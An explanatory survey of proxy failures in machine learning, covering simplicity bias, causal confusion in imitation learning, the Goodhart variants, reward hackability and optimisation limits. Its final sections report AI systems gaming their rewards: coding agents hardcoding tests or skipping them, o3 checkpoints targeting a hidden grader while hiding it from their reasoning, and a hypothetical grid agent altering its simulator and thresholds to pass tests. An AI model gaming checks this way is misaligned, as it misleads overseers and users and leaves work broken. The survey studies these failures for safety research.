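Simplicity, like scale, can make a cue more available. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) counted a feature as simpler if a boundary needed fewer straight pieces to separate the classes with it. In one test, each image had a handwritten digit above a photograph, with a zero above a car in the first class and a one above a truck in the second. Either half alone was enough to label every image correctly.

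Networks trained on pictures that each contained a digit and a vehicle used only the digits. Their accuracy fell to chance when the researchers shuffled the digits among the pictures, but shuffling the vehicles made no difference. In synthetic data, networks relied on the simplest feature even when it was less predictive than the complex ones, so the bias also reduced their accuracy on ordinary test data. Two common remedies, combining several networks and training on deliberately altered inputs, could fail to help.

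Hermann and colleagues varied how available a cue was to the network separately from how well it predicted the label. In one experiment, each picture contained a circle and a square, and the colour of each gave evidence about the label. A standard image network relied too heavily on the circle when it was larger, even if the square predicted the label better. In photographs of birds on land and water backgrounds, shrinking the background or removing its colour made the network better at recognising birds on the "wrong" background, such as water birds on land.

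More recent papers differ on what happens to the harder feature. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) reports signs that networks lose it altogether in a ten-class version of the stacked-picture test when the digits alone are enough to classify the training data. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) applies a spectral analysis, which ranks learned features by the size of their components, to the original test and finds that networks do learn the vehicle half. The two results may concern different networks and measures, but the second suggests that a network can contain information about the intended condition even if its output barely depends on it.

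*Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) finds that, on images where fine texture matters, networks learn from a few coarse cues even though many fine ones together predict the label better. The networks can learn the fine cues when the coarse ones no longer compete with them. The paper also cites evidence that training methods without gradients favour simple solutions, perhaps because far more settings of the weights produce a simple rule than a complex one. Replacing gradient descent would then not be enough to remove the bias.

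### The brake light

In imitation learning, the expert's own actions can create the proxy. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with a network that learns to drive from recordings of a human driver. The camera shows the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network learns to brake when the light is on. If the developers cover the dashboard, the same kind of network learns to brake for pedestrians and drives well.

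The causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect, has these arrows:

- from a pedestrian in the road now to the driver's braking now;
- from a pedestrian a moment ago to the driver's braking a moment ago, and to a pedestrian still being there now;
- from the driver's braking a moment ago to the light now.

The light and the driver's braking go together because the pedestrian who made the driver brake a moment ago is usually still there, not because the light causes the braking. The earlier situation and action are a *confounder*, a common cause that makes two things vary together although neither causes the other.

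The rule "brake if the light is on" can score well on held-out data. Suppose a recording has 1,000 frames and five stops of 20 frames each, and the light shows whether the driver was braking in the previous frame. The rule is wrong in the first frame of each stop, when the light is still off, and in the first frame after each stop, when it is still on. It makes 10 errors in 1,000 frames, so its accuracy is 99%, and it would do about as well on other recordings of the same driver.

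When the network drives, the light shows what the network did one frame earlier instead of reflecting a human's reaction to pedestrians. The car starts with the light off, so a network that brakes only when the light is on never brakes and misses all five stops. If something made it brake once, the light would come on and it would keep braking. A real network would probably combine the light with other cues and fail less completely, but each of its errors would still affect its next input. This distribution shift happens even if the roads, weather and pedestrians exactly match the recordings.

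The recordings contain cases that distinguish the two rules, at the start and end of each stop, but these make up only 1% of the frames, so a training run that tolerates 1% error can leave the light rule in place. More input makes this worse because the light improves predictions of the driver's next action in the recordings. The developers need to know what the driver would do if somebody switched the light on by hand, and the driver would ignore it. De Haan and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, a policy can be right about such cases only if it has the correct causal graph.

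### Tests on games and simulated driving

To test this, de Haan and colleagues used two simulated control tasks (getting a car up a hill and making a one-legged robot hop) and three Atari games. They ran each task with and without the expert's previous action in the input, shown, for example, as a number in a corner of the game screen. They kept the networks and demonstrations otherwise the same.

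All the policies had almost no error on held-out expert data. But those that could see the previous action needed many more demonstrations to play as well as the others, or never matched them. In Pong, they predicted the expert's moves better than the other policies but scored lower when they played.

De Haan and colleagues point to the same pattern in earlier driving experiments by Dequan Wang and colleagues, set in the video game GTA V. One policy received the car's recent path as an extra input:

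| | With recent path | Without recent path |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on held-out data (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

A developer who picked the policy with the lower prediction error would have picked the one that drove worse. The experiment doesn't isolate the cause as well as the games do, because the differences in interventions and collisions are fairly noisy and a car's path contains useful information as well as traces of its past actions.

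### Finding out what the expert responded to

De Haan and colleagues repaired the policy by finding out which inputs influenced the expert. Any subset of the n input variables could have done so, which leaves 2ⁿ possibilities, or over a billion for the 30 numbers that encode a Pong screen. They trained a single network to cover all of them by setting a random subset of the variables to zero during training and giving the network a list of those that remained. Afterwards they could make it act on any subset.

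They searched for the right subset in two ways. In *policy execution*, the network plays whole episodes with different subsets. A regression estimates how much each variable adds to the total reward, and the search tries the promising subsets more often. In *expert queries*, the researchers collect the situations where policies with different subsets disagree most and ask the expert what to do in them. In the driving example, these would include a pedestrian in the road with the light off. This way, the expert doesn't have to label thousands of ordinary frames.

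On the hill and hopping tasks, policy execution found the true causes within tens of episodes and produced a policy that performed nearly as well as one that had never seen the previous action. It also improved play in all three Atari games. Expert queries worked on the two control tasks and needed far fewer questions than DAgger, the usual method of asking an expert about situations the learner gets into. They did not work on the Atari games, possibly because agreement with the expert is an imperfect proxy for the score.

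Both searches need something the recordings lack, either an expert to query or a reliable reward for whole episodes. They also need each variable to represent one thing. When de Haan and colleagues mixed the hill task's variables with a fixed rotation, the result fell from −137 to −145 for the search using policy execution and from −140 to −165 for the one using expert queries. The repair worked in these test settings, but they did not try it on real driving.

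Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, avoid the need for expert queries or rewards by randomizing the starting situation of each demonstration. Earlier events then cannot link the brake light to a pedestrian in the first frame. Their method keeps an input feature if some part of the starting state is statistically related both to that feature and to what the expert does soon afterwards, and masks all other features. They prove that, under certain assumptions and with enough demonstrations, the method will not mask any feature the expert used.

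In a pole-balancing task, the method masked a coloured square that revealed the previous action, and the policy did almost as well as when researchers covered the square by hand. A performance gap remained in a two-jointed arm task, probably because the features were not cleanly separated. The method also requires control over the starting state, which is easy in a simulator but hard on a public road.

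A person can also tell the robot what matters. *CIVIL* (Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that learns to pick up a cup that always stands next to a bowl. As with u and v, infinitely many weights fit the demonstrations, and more demonstrations of the same kind don't narrow them down. The teacher therefore sticks markers on relevant objects and names them aloud. The robot first learns from images that show only those objects. A second network then learns to extract the same features from full images, so the robot doesn't need the markers or instructions when it is in use.

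Ten people taught a robot to put a cup under a coffee machine using two methods, with five minutes for each. They gave about 11 ordinary demonstrations with one method and about 9 demonstrations with markers and instructions with the other. Robots trained with the markers and instructions succeeded more than 77% of the time, compared with about 40% for robots trained on ordinary demonstrations. The study was small, and eight of the ten participants had interacted with robots before. The approach also depends on the teacher being able to point to what matters, which is easier for a cup than for the intent behind a written request.

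None of this removes confounders that are missing from the input. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) uses earlier parts of a demonstration to separate the expert's policy from hidden noise that affects both situations and actions. This works if the noise is added to the action and stops having an effect after a known number of steps.

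### Rewards learned from preferences

Policy execution would not reliably fix the problem if the reward that guides it had the same fault. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied rewards that a model learns from people's choices between examples of behaviour. Irrelevant features, noise in the choices and incomplete views of the situation could all make the model reward the wrong thing. A policy trained on such a reward moved away from the cases the model had learned from, and earned high learned reward but low true reward. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this *reward confusion* and treats it as causal confusion in the reward model.

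### General-purpose robot policies

Training on more data may not prevent these problems, though developers of general-purpose robots hope it will. They train one policy on demonstrations from many laboratories and control it with spoken or written instructions. Xing and colleagues tested three policies trained on the Open X-Embodiment collection, which has more than a million recorded episodes. When told to put a spoon on a towel, all three consistently went to pick up a Coke can instead. The spoon task and the can came from different parts of the collection, so the policies had apparently followed the scene rather than the instruction.

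π0, a policy already trained on large robot datasets, showed the same fault after further training on 20 demonstrations of moving a tissue bag, all filmed from the left, and 20 of moving a snack bag, all filmed from the right. Both bags were on the table every time. When the camera views were swapped, π0 often ignored the instruction and moved the bag associated with the view. It succeeded only 20% of the time.

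This happens easily when each laboratory films a few tasks from a few viewpoints. Xing and colleagues measure the association between tasks and viewpoints on a scale from 0 to 1. For two collections that share no tasks or viewpoints, the association is 4/(C + 4), where C is the total variety within the collections, in bits. The association is 1 when each collection has one task and one viewpoint (C = 0), and falls to 0.25 when each has eight tasks and eight viewpoints, all equally common (C = 12). Variety within each collection weakens the shortcut but doesn't remove it, because the viewpoint still shows which collection an episode came from.

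The scale effect from the two-feature example may also contribute. The datasets that make up Open X-Embodiment differ more in their images than in their instructions, and Xing and colleagues suggest that this is why policies follow the images.

Demonstrations that connected the two sets worked better. When the researchers added a third object and filmed it from both sides, so that the viewpoint changed but the task did not, success with swapped views rose from 20% to 75%, and they no longer saw π0 follow the viewpoint. Generating artificial images of each scene from the other side raised success to 55%. These results come from a single robot arm with a few trials per condition, but the change in data was small and specific.

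### Whether larger models and more data remove the problem

Controlled experiments show that extra capacity doesn't guarantee a network will learn the harder cue, because a rule that already fits the training data leaves no error for that capacity to correct. In the stacked-picture test, larger networks also ignored the vehicles. Hermann and colleagues found that bias towards the easier cue increased with depth, and *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) notes that larger networks often favour simple solutions too. Size can help in other settings, and among safety filters the smaller models have shown the larger shortcuts. Most of the controlled experiments used networks much smaller than the leading models of 2026, so they don't show how strong the bias is in those models.

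The case for more data is stronger. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) models a learner as choosing the rule that gives the shortest description of its data. The description's length is the number of bits needed to state the rule plus the number needed to correct its predictions on N examples. A complicated rule takes more bits to state, however large N is, but it can still give a shorter description if its better predictions save enough bits on corrections.

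Suppose the right rule takes 1,000 more bits to state than the proxy, but the proxy needs 0.1 more bits to encode each example. The learner switches to the right rule after 1,000 / 0.1 = 10,000 examples. If more varied data raises the proxy's excess to 0.5 bits per example, the learner switches after 2,000. If the proxy fits every example, it needs no extra bits, and more data of the same kind will never cause a switch. Marty and colleagues tested the theory on coloured digits and found that networks changed which features they used as the amount of data grew, roughly as the theory predicts.

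More varied training data can also strengthen a proxy. Xing and colleagues increased the number of camera viewpoints in a simulated training set from 2 to 10, but gave each task its own viewpoint. The policy's success on new combinations of task and viewpoint dropped to zero because each viewpoint now identified the exact task.

Marty and colleagues describe a related risk with very large datasets. Their digits also carried watermarks, small patterns that reveal which environment a picture came from and so help to predict its label in that environment. Memorising many watermarks takes a lot of bits, so with a moderate amount of data the theory favours the digit's shape, which works in every environment. With enough data, the added accuracy justifies memorising the watermarks, and the learner replaces a rule that works in new environments with one that is slightly more accurate in the old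 ones.

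## How optimising a proxy changes its relation to the goal

Optimising a proxy can change how well it indicates the goal, even without a change of environment. A search for high proxy scores turns up unusual cases, and a proxy that tracks the goal well in ordinary cases may track it badly in those. This differs from a network that memorises watermarks, which does badly in new environments but doesn't change what the watermarks indicate in the old ones.

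In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) describe four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Several often operate at once. They imagine a regulator who cares about a goal but can observe only a proxy, and accepts only cases whose proxy score exceeds a threshold. Raising the threshold means optimising harder. The regulator could be a central bank, a developer choosing among trained filters, or a training algorithm that favours some policies over others.

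### Regressional: selecting for luck

Suppose a developer trains many versions of a request filter, tests them all, and releases the one with the highest score. A version's score is U = V + X, where V is its true quality compared with the average version and X is luck in the choice of test cases. V and X are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. One version scores 4.

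Its luck X must then equal 4 − V, so the probability density of V is proportional to

exp(−v²/2) · exp(−(4 − v)²/2) = exp(−4) · exp(−(v − 2)²)

This is a bell curve centred on 2, so the version's expected quality is 2, and luck accounts for the other half of its score. If the variance of X is σ² instead of 1, the expected quality at a score of u is u/(1 + σ²).

Manheim and Garrabrant regard this as the most fundamental of the four effects because it occurs with every inexact proxy. It is also mild, since each extra point of score still adds half a point of expected quality. The developer should therefore release the top scorer, but test it again on new cases before relying on its score.

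### When large errors are common

The result depends on how quickly large errors become rare, which statisticians call the thickness of the distribution's *tail*. Suppose V stays normal but the density of the error X falls off only as exp(−|x|). For a high score u, the density of V is then proportional to exp(−v²/2) · exp(−(u − v)). This is a bell curve centred on 1 for every such u, so a version that scores 20 is no better, on average, than one that scores 4.

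An error with a power-law tail is worse. If the density of X is proportional to 1/(3 + x²)², the expected quality at a high score is roughly 4/u, so it shrinks as the score grows:

| Score | Expected quality, normal error | Expected quality, exponential tail | Expected quality, power-law tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 5 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 10 | 1.0 | 0.2 |

With normal errors, a score of 20 most likely comes from very high quality combined with a lot of luck. If the errors instead follow a power law, a single enormous piece of luck is far more likely than any such combination, so a high score is evidence of luck and little else. The result depends on how heavy the tail of luck is relative to the tail of quality. If both had the same heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean, they would be interchangeable, and each would again account for half of the score on average.

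*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves results of this kind. It distinguishes a *weak* Goodhart's law, under which further optimisation is useless for the goal, from a *strong* one, under which it is harmful. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) also describes a *benign* regime, in which the goal has the heavier tail and optimisation stays useful. It takes the term from *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025). The exponential column behaves like the weak regime and the power-law column like the strong one. These papers track the correlation between proxy and goal among the top scorers, which can be slightly misleading. In the normal example, that correlation also shrinks towards zero because the top scores bunch together, even though expected quality keeps rising.

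Even in the power-law column, heavy selection loses only the gains from lighter selection. As long as the error is independent of quality, better versions are at least as likely to pass the threshold, so the expected quality of those that pass is at least the average of all versions. Selection does worse than a random pick only if the error is linked to quality, with the largest errors occurring where quality is low.

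Suppose one version in 1,000 has a fault that lowers its quality to −5 and raises its score to 10, perhaps because it has memorised the test cases. The other versions have normal errors as before. Among versions that score above 4, the sound ones outnumber the faulty ones by more than two to one, and the average quality is about 0. Above 8, almost no sound versions remain, and the average is −5. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* extends the theory to errors that depend on the goal. This matters for trained controls because their errors and their quality usually have causes in common. In the worst case the paper describes, the expected value of the goal falls without limit.

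### Extremal: leaving the range where the proxy worked

In the extremal variant, the error need not involve luck. Suppose an irrigation controller is trained on fields that received up to 2 units of water a day, and that x units bring a true benefit of x − x²/20. Between 0 and 2 units, the straight line "benefit = x" is off by at most 0.2, so a simple model trained on these fields could easily learn it. A controller that maximises the line will use as much water as is available. The true benefit peaks at 5 with 10 units, falls back to 0 at 20, and is −15 at 30.

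Manheim and Garrabrant call this *model insufficiency*. The same relationship holds everywhere, but the model learns it accurately only near the training data. A richer model and data from wetter fields would fix it. In a *change of regime*, the learned relationship is correct for the observed cases, but a different one holds elsewhere. For instance, wind gauges may read too low once the wind exceeds what they were built for. A controller that shuts down a turbine when the reading gets too high could then leave it running in the worst storms.

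Fresh tests from the old range, which are enough to expose a lucky score, don't expose either kind of error.

### Causal: acting on the proxy

If someone selects the rooms with high thermostat readings from a set of existing rooms, most of them will be warm. That link between reading and warmth no longer holds if someone intervenes by putting a lamp under the sensor, which produces a high reading even in a cold room.

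Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish three places to intervene. The lamp warms the air next to the sensor, an *intermediary* on the causal path from the room's warmth to the reading. Rewriting the reading in software would be *metric manipulation*, as when a teacher changes the grades. The third is a *shared cause*. If two tests partly depend on general test-taking skill, a teacher who trains that skill raises both scores but makes each a poorer guide to the other. The students may still be better off, but further optimisation of the score achieves less and may be counterproductive.

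Optimising a proxy can change its relation to the goal even when the optimiser understands how the world works. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a regulator who has a correct model of the wind but builds so many windmills in one place that they alter it. For a learned controller, the risk depends on which parts of the causal path its actions can reach. A heating system that can operate only the boiler has to warm the room to raise the thermometer reading. If it could also switch on a lamp near the thermometer, and its reward came from the reading, training would favour whichever raised the reading more easily.

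### Adversarial: someone else acts on the proxy

The pressure can also come from people with their own goals, such as those who want dangerous help and drop the phrase that a request filter blocks. They don't always need to disguise anything. Suppose a company screens job applications with a learned filter that scores suitability but adds points for an unrelated page layout. An agency that wants its clients hired can put forward the clients who already use that layout. Its clients will then be overrepresented among the applicants who pass, even though, across all possible applicants, the layout is no more common among its clients than among other people. Manheim and Garrabrant model this with an agent who chooses its own selection rule after seeing the regulator's. Even weak selection by the agent can then divert the regulator's selection to the agent's purpose.

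In the other adversarial cases, the regulator creates the pressure by offering an incentive. The standard story, which may not be true, is that British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, and people began to breed them. Breeding was a way to produce dead cobras that the authorities had not considered. A reward in reinforcement learning creates similar pressure because it gives the learner its objective. The robot arm that flipped the red block had found a way to raise the block's bottom face that its designers had overlooked.

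### Features that the proxy leaves out

Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell studied such omissions in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020). Neth describes their model and criticises its main condition in *Against Proxy Optimization*. In the model, a state of the world is a list of n features, each with a minimum value. True utility increases with every feature, but the proxy depends on only some of them. A cost function, which also increases with every feature, limits which states are feasible.

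In this model, maximising the proxy drives every omitted feature to its minimum. If an omitted feature were still above its minimum, the optimiser could free some resources by lowering it slightly, without reducing proxy utility. Using those resources to increase a feature included in the proxy would raise proxy utility, so it could not have been at its maximum.

Neth's example has two features, happiness and beauty, but the same numbers fit a heating system. Let x be comfort near the sensor and y comfort in the rest of the building. True utility is x + y, and the proxy is x alone. Limited power keeps 2ˣ + 2ʸ at or below 20, and neither feature can fall below 0.

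| State | x | y | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| No spare power left | 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |
| Best possible state | 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 |

At first the system can use spare power to heat the area around the sensor, and true utility rises. Once the spare power runs out, heating that area further takes heat from the rest of the building, and true utility ends up well below where it started.

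To show that such losses are general, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add a condition called *compactness*. It requires that, for any level of utility, the feasible states (ignoring the features' minimum values) with at least that much utility form a closed and bounded set. In the model, compactness holds if and only if optimising any proxy eventually pushes true utility below any given level, provided that some omitted feature can fall far enough.

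Neth thinks the condition is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because the omitted feature may not be able to fall far enough. If the heating system starts at (2, 2), maximising the proxy raises true utility from 4 to 4.25, even though compactness holds. The condition is too strong because it excludes every utility function with a limit to how bad things can get. Such a limit is plausible, and it doesn't prevent harm from optimising a proxy.

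Neth proposes two replacements. *Minimal balance* requires that every best feasible state has at least one omitted feature above its minimum, so the state that maximises the proxy can't be a best state. *Actual balance* requires that some omitted feature is currently above its minimum, and that every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the current state, so optimising the proxy eventually makes things worse than doing nothing. The start at (3, 3) meets this second condition, but the start at (2, 2) does not.

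The actual balance condition comes close to assuming the conclusion, since under the theorem the omitted feature already falls to its minimum, and the condition adds that this is bad. But people can judge case by case whether the condition holds. A building manager, for example, can say whether any amount of warmth near the sensor would make up for an unheated building. The results describe only the end point, not how soon the decline starts. They also assume that the optimiser controls all the features and that improving one always uses resources that could have gone to another.

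### Why a safe proxy is so hard to find

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues define exactly what it means for a proxy never to mislead, however a system optimises it. A proxy reward and a true reward are *hackable* if there are two policies such that the proxy ranks one higher and the true reward ranks the other higher. If there is no such pair, they are *unhackable*. Ties are allowed, so an unhackable proxy may rank a better policy equal to a worse one, but it never ranks the worse one higher.

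Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, it is hackable because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom, it is unhackable as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. Small changes in the true values can also matter. A proxy that values all rooms equally is unhackable if their true values are 1, 1.5 and 2. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the proxy wrongly ranks the attic and bedroom (true value 2.5) above the kitchen alone.

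The proxy for attic and bedroom also fails if the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans only the attic, and does so 90% of the time, scores 0.9 on both the proxy and the true reward. A robot that always cleans only the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy but 1 on the true reward, so the two measures rank the robots in opposite orders.

Skalse and colleagues call a proxy unhackable if no change of policy raises the expected proxy reward while lowering the expected true reward. They prove that, over the set of all policies in a finite environment, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards treats all policies as equal. A policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, so each reward function corresponds to a direction in the space of those frequencies. If two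 directions differ, some small step goes up along one and down along the other. The result also holds for the set of policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy, because that set still has room for such steps, and for the set of nearly deterministic policies.

When the list of policies is finite, the small steps may not be available, and some informative unhackable proxy always exists. A developer who chooses among ten finished filters is therefore in a better position than one who lets training adjust millions of parameters, but the proxy that developer uses may still be hackable.

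The definition counts a proxy as hackable even because of policies that training would never encounter, and Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that it is arguably too strict. For example, a dishwashing reward is hackable because it ranks washing dishes above solving climate change, but no robot will solve climate change while learning to wash dishes. They write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". They suggest that later definitions could ignore small losses of true reward, or weight each pair of policies by the chance that training encounters it.

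### Why true reward rises and then falls

Karwowski and colleagues use the same space of frequencies to explain when training on a proxy first helps and then harms. Each policy is a point in this space, and the points together form a polytope, a solid with flat faces. Training resembles steepest ascent, which moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest.

Inside the solid, nothing restricts the path, so it goes straight in the proxy's direction. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90°, the true reward rises too. When the path reaches a face, it has to turn and run along that face. The new direction is the best one still available for increasing the proxy, but it may reduce the true reward.

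Suppose that, in two dimensions, the proxy increases fastest to the east and the true reward increases fastest 60° north of east. Moving one unit east adds 1 to the proxy and 0.5 to the true reward. The path then meets a wall that runs 60° south of east. Each unit along the wall adds 0.5 to the proxy but subtracts 0.5 from the true reward. After two units along the wall, the proxy is 2 higher than at the start and the true reward is 0.5 lower.

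Slowing growth in the proxy is a warning that further optimisation may reduce the true reward. Here, growth slowed from 1 per unit of distance to 0.5 at the wall. Along steepest ascent, growth can only slow down, and slower growth means a larger angle φ between the path and the proxy's direction. If θ is the angle between the proxy and the true reward, the angle between the path and the true reward can be as large as φ + θ. The true reward can fall along the path only if this sum exceeds 90°, which is equivalent to cos φ < sin θ.

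Under the resulting stopping rule, developers choose a θ that they believe is at least as large as the real angle, and stop training as soon as the proxy's gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ times the length of the proxy's reward vector. In the example, sin 60° is about 0.87, so training stops at the wall with a true reward of 0.5.

Karwowski and colleagues tested this in small artificial worlds, including grids, trees and random environments of up to 512 states, using randomly drawn pairs of rewards and proxies at various angles to each other. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. That is often enough to worry about, but results from random rewards in small worlds are weak evidence of how often it happens with rewards people design for real tasks.

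The stopping rule prevented every fall, but it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of environment, because it guards against the worst direction the true reward could have. If the true reward in the example had pointed 60° south of east, following the wall would have been ideal, but the rule would still have stopped. The loss tended to be smaller when θ was small.

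The rule also needs information that developers may not have. If the real angle is larger than θ, the protection can fail completely. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from expensive but trustworthy evaluations, such as expert judgement. The distance between policies is also hard to estimate in a large environment, because it depends on how often each policy takes each action in each state.

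### How bad the outcome can get

Two papers from 2026 examine whether the fall could be catastrophic. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) considers objectives that score only outcomes, not the actions that led to them. It describes a coding agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid and is rewarded for keeping outages low and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, triggered when a sensor reading crosses a threshold. A capable agent could loosen the thresholds and alter the simulator so that the tests still pass. The shutdown control would then miss the cases it was meant to catch, creating a risk of a catastrophic blackout. An agent acting at random would be unlikely to get any of its changes accepted.

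Their main theorem gives the minimum number of bits of information about the true reward that a fixed proxy must contain to be safe when a highly capable agent optimises it. This minimum is D/p. D is the gap between the performance the designers require and the performance they would get from an agent optimising an arbitrary objective. p is the greatest chance, averaged over possible environments, that the agent could bring about any one particular outcome. D is divided by p because the best outcome may turn out to be unreachable, in which case the proxy has to identify another safe one, and so on down a long list.

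The formula can give a modest minimum. If the required performance is 0.5, arbitrary objectives achieve 0.01 and p is one in a million, D is about 2.3 bits and the minimum is about 2.3 million bits, the size of a small photograph file. Marklund and colleagues reach far larger numbers because they suppose that specifying one safe outcome could take terabytes and that the list could contain millions or billions of outcomes.

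The theorem also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other, but a person who dislikes one blackout probably dislikes most of them. A second version allows groups of outcomes that share the same value. Its bound is much smaller if an agent can reach some member of a group much more easily than it can reach any particular member. Marklund and colleagues expect the bound to stay large because similar outcomes tend to be reachable or unreachable together. Their reasoning is plausible for near-identical outcomes but less so for a group as broad as "no blackout".

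*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista et al., 2026) examines whether a strict enough test could screen out every catastrophic proxy. In one example, a system controls two railway switches with four possible combined settings. People value three of the settings at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, which makes two trains collide, at 0. A proxy that matches the first three values but gives the collision a value of 1 is correct for 75% of the settings, but a strong optimiser will choose the collision because it has the highest proxy value.

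Twenty on/off switches have 1,048,576 possible settings. A proxy can match human values on more than 99.9999% of them and still rank the worst one highest. If people consider no setting perfect, only complete agreement between the proxy and human values rules this out. In a continuous world, a proxy can pass any test that tolerates a small rate of disagreement and still rank the worst point highest, because it can match human values almost everywhere and have a narrow spike at that point.

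Including every feature people care about doesn't fully solve the problem either. A restaurant's system may correctly count both the number of meals and customer satisfaction as good, but give them the wrong relative weights. It could then give up satisfaction entirely to produce more meals, depending on which combinations of the two are possible.

These proofs show that catastrophic proxies exist, but they don't show that training would produce one. Cross and colleagues expect the most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned with people's values. Neural networks also tend to learn simple rules, which may help because a spike at exactly the worst point is a complicated exception. This tendency offers less protection if the simplest rule that passes the test is itself a bad proxy.

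### Limiting the pressure

Many proxies can stay useful if they aren't optimised too strongly. Marklund and colleagues prove a version of this, which they call *Goldilocks' law*. They penalise the agent for moving away from the best policies available to someone who has no information about the environment or the true reward. With this penalty, however few bits the designers can communicate, there is some proxy and some level of optimisation pressure at which the agent does better than those policies. The result requires that some of the uninformed policies would actually perform better than others. Like the catastrophe results, it proves only existence. It doesn't identify the right level of pressure, and the gain could be tiny.

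Cross and colleagues recommend *quantilizers*, which choose at random from the top-scoring fraction of options instead of taking the best. In the railway example with 20 switches, a maximiser picks the collision every time. A quantilizer that picks evenly from the top 1% of settings picks it about once in 10,500 decisions, but it also usually misses the best setting. Over 10,000 independent decisions, the chance of at least one collision is still about 61%. Developers of language models already use something similar when they penalise a model for moving far from its pretrained version during reinforcement learning.

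Maier and colleagues want a principled limit on optimisation for general-purpose AI. They argue that a proxy for human preferences can go wrong in so many ways that the strong regime is a plausible default, and that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. The supporting theorems cover only particular families of distributions, and applying them to real systems requires a judgement about tails that nobody has measured. They suggest stopping optimisation early to leave a safety margin, but developers who can't locate the breaking point can't tell how large that margin is.

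Neth describes a strategy that needs less foresight, called "chill optimization". Developers optimise a proxy until things start to get worse, then stop and look for a better one. They need to notice only whether true utility is rising or falling, not measure it. Even that can be hard, since harm may be delayed or have some other cause, and developers can stop only if the system lets people switch it off. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell had proposed continually changing the proxy so that it covers the features that currently matter most and least. This works in their model, but as Neth points out, it requires measuring those features, and developers used a proxy because the features were hard to measure. Marklund and colleagues suggest that agents keep learning what people want while acting, for example by asking about outcomes they are unsure of.

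For a request filter, chill optimization would mean testing each version on cases where the proxy and the intended condition give different answers, keeping those cases out of training, and stopping when the score on them falls. Using this score to decide when to stop still puts some selection pressure on it, but much less than training on it would.

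## Reward functions and AI judges that reward the wrong thing

Nearly every proxy reward can be hacked in principle, so a developer needs to know which of its flaws a model will learn to exploit during training, and how soon. Early evidence came mostly from individual cases that researchers found by chance.

### The boat and the hand

In 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game, using the game's score as the reward. They wanted the boat to finish the race quickly, and the score was a proxy for that. Players earn points by hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where the targets reappear, and it drove in circles there, hitting the same ones repeatedly. It kept crashing into other boats and catching fire, but it scored more than it could have by finishing the race.

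The simulated hand that hovered between an object and the camera was supposed to grip the object, but the proxy was whether a person viewing the camera image thought the hand was gripping it.

Both failures were easy to spot. Watching the boat for a minute was enough, and a second camera would have revealed what the hand was doing. Developers now use reinforcement learning for work that takes much longer to check, such as writing software.

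### Coding agents that satisfy the tests

For a coding agent, the intended condition is that the program does what the user asked for, and the usual proxy is that it passes a set of automatic tests. An agent can pass the tests without solving the task, for instance by writing the expected outputs into the program or marking the difficult tests to be skipped.

Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* states that current AIs routinely hardcode test cases, train on the test set and downplay problems to score well. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) states that the documents companies publish with recent leading models also show reward hacking, and that the hacks have become more varied and sophisticated as models have become more capable. Both statements are general and give no rates.

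*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied checkpoints (saved intermediate versions) of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 from a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Two checkpoints took actions aimed at the grader, the process that scores their output, in 39–42% of transcripts from evaluations designed to reveal this behaviour. They mentioned the grader in their written reasoning in only 30–32% of transcripts, so a developer who read the reasoning would have missed some of the cases. In one transcript, a model added unrelated text-handling code to its program because a hidden file in its working environment, grader.py, checked for it.

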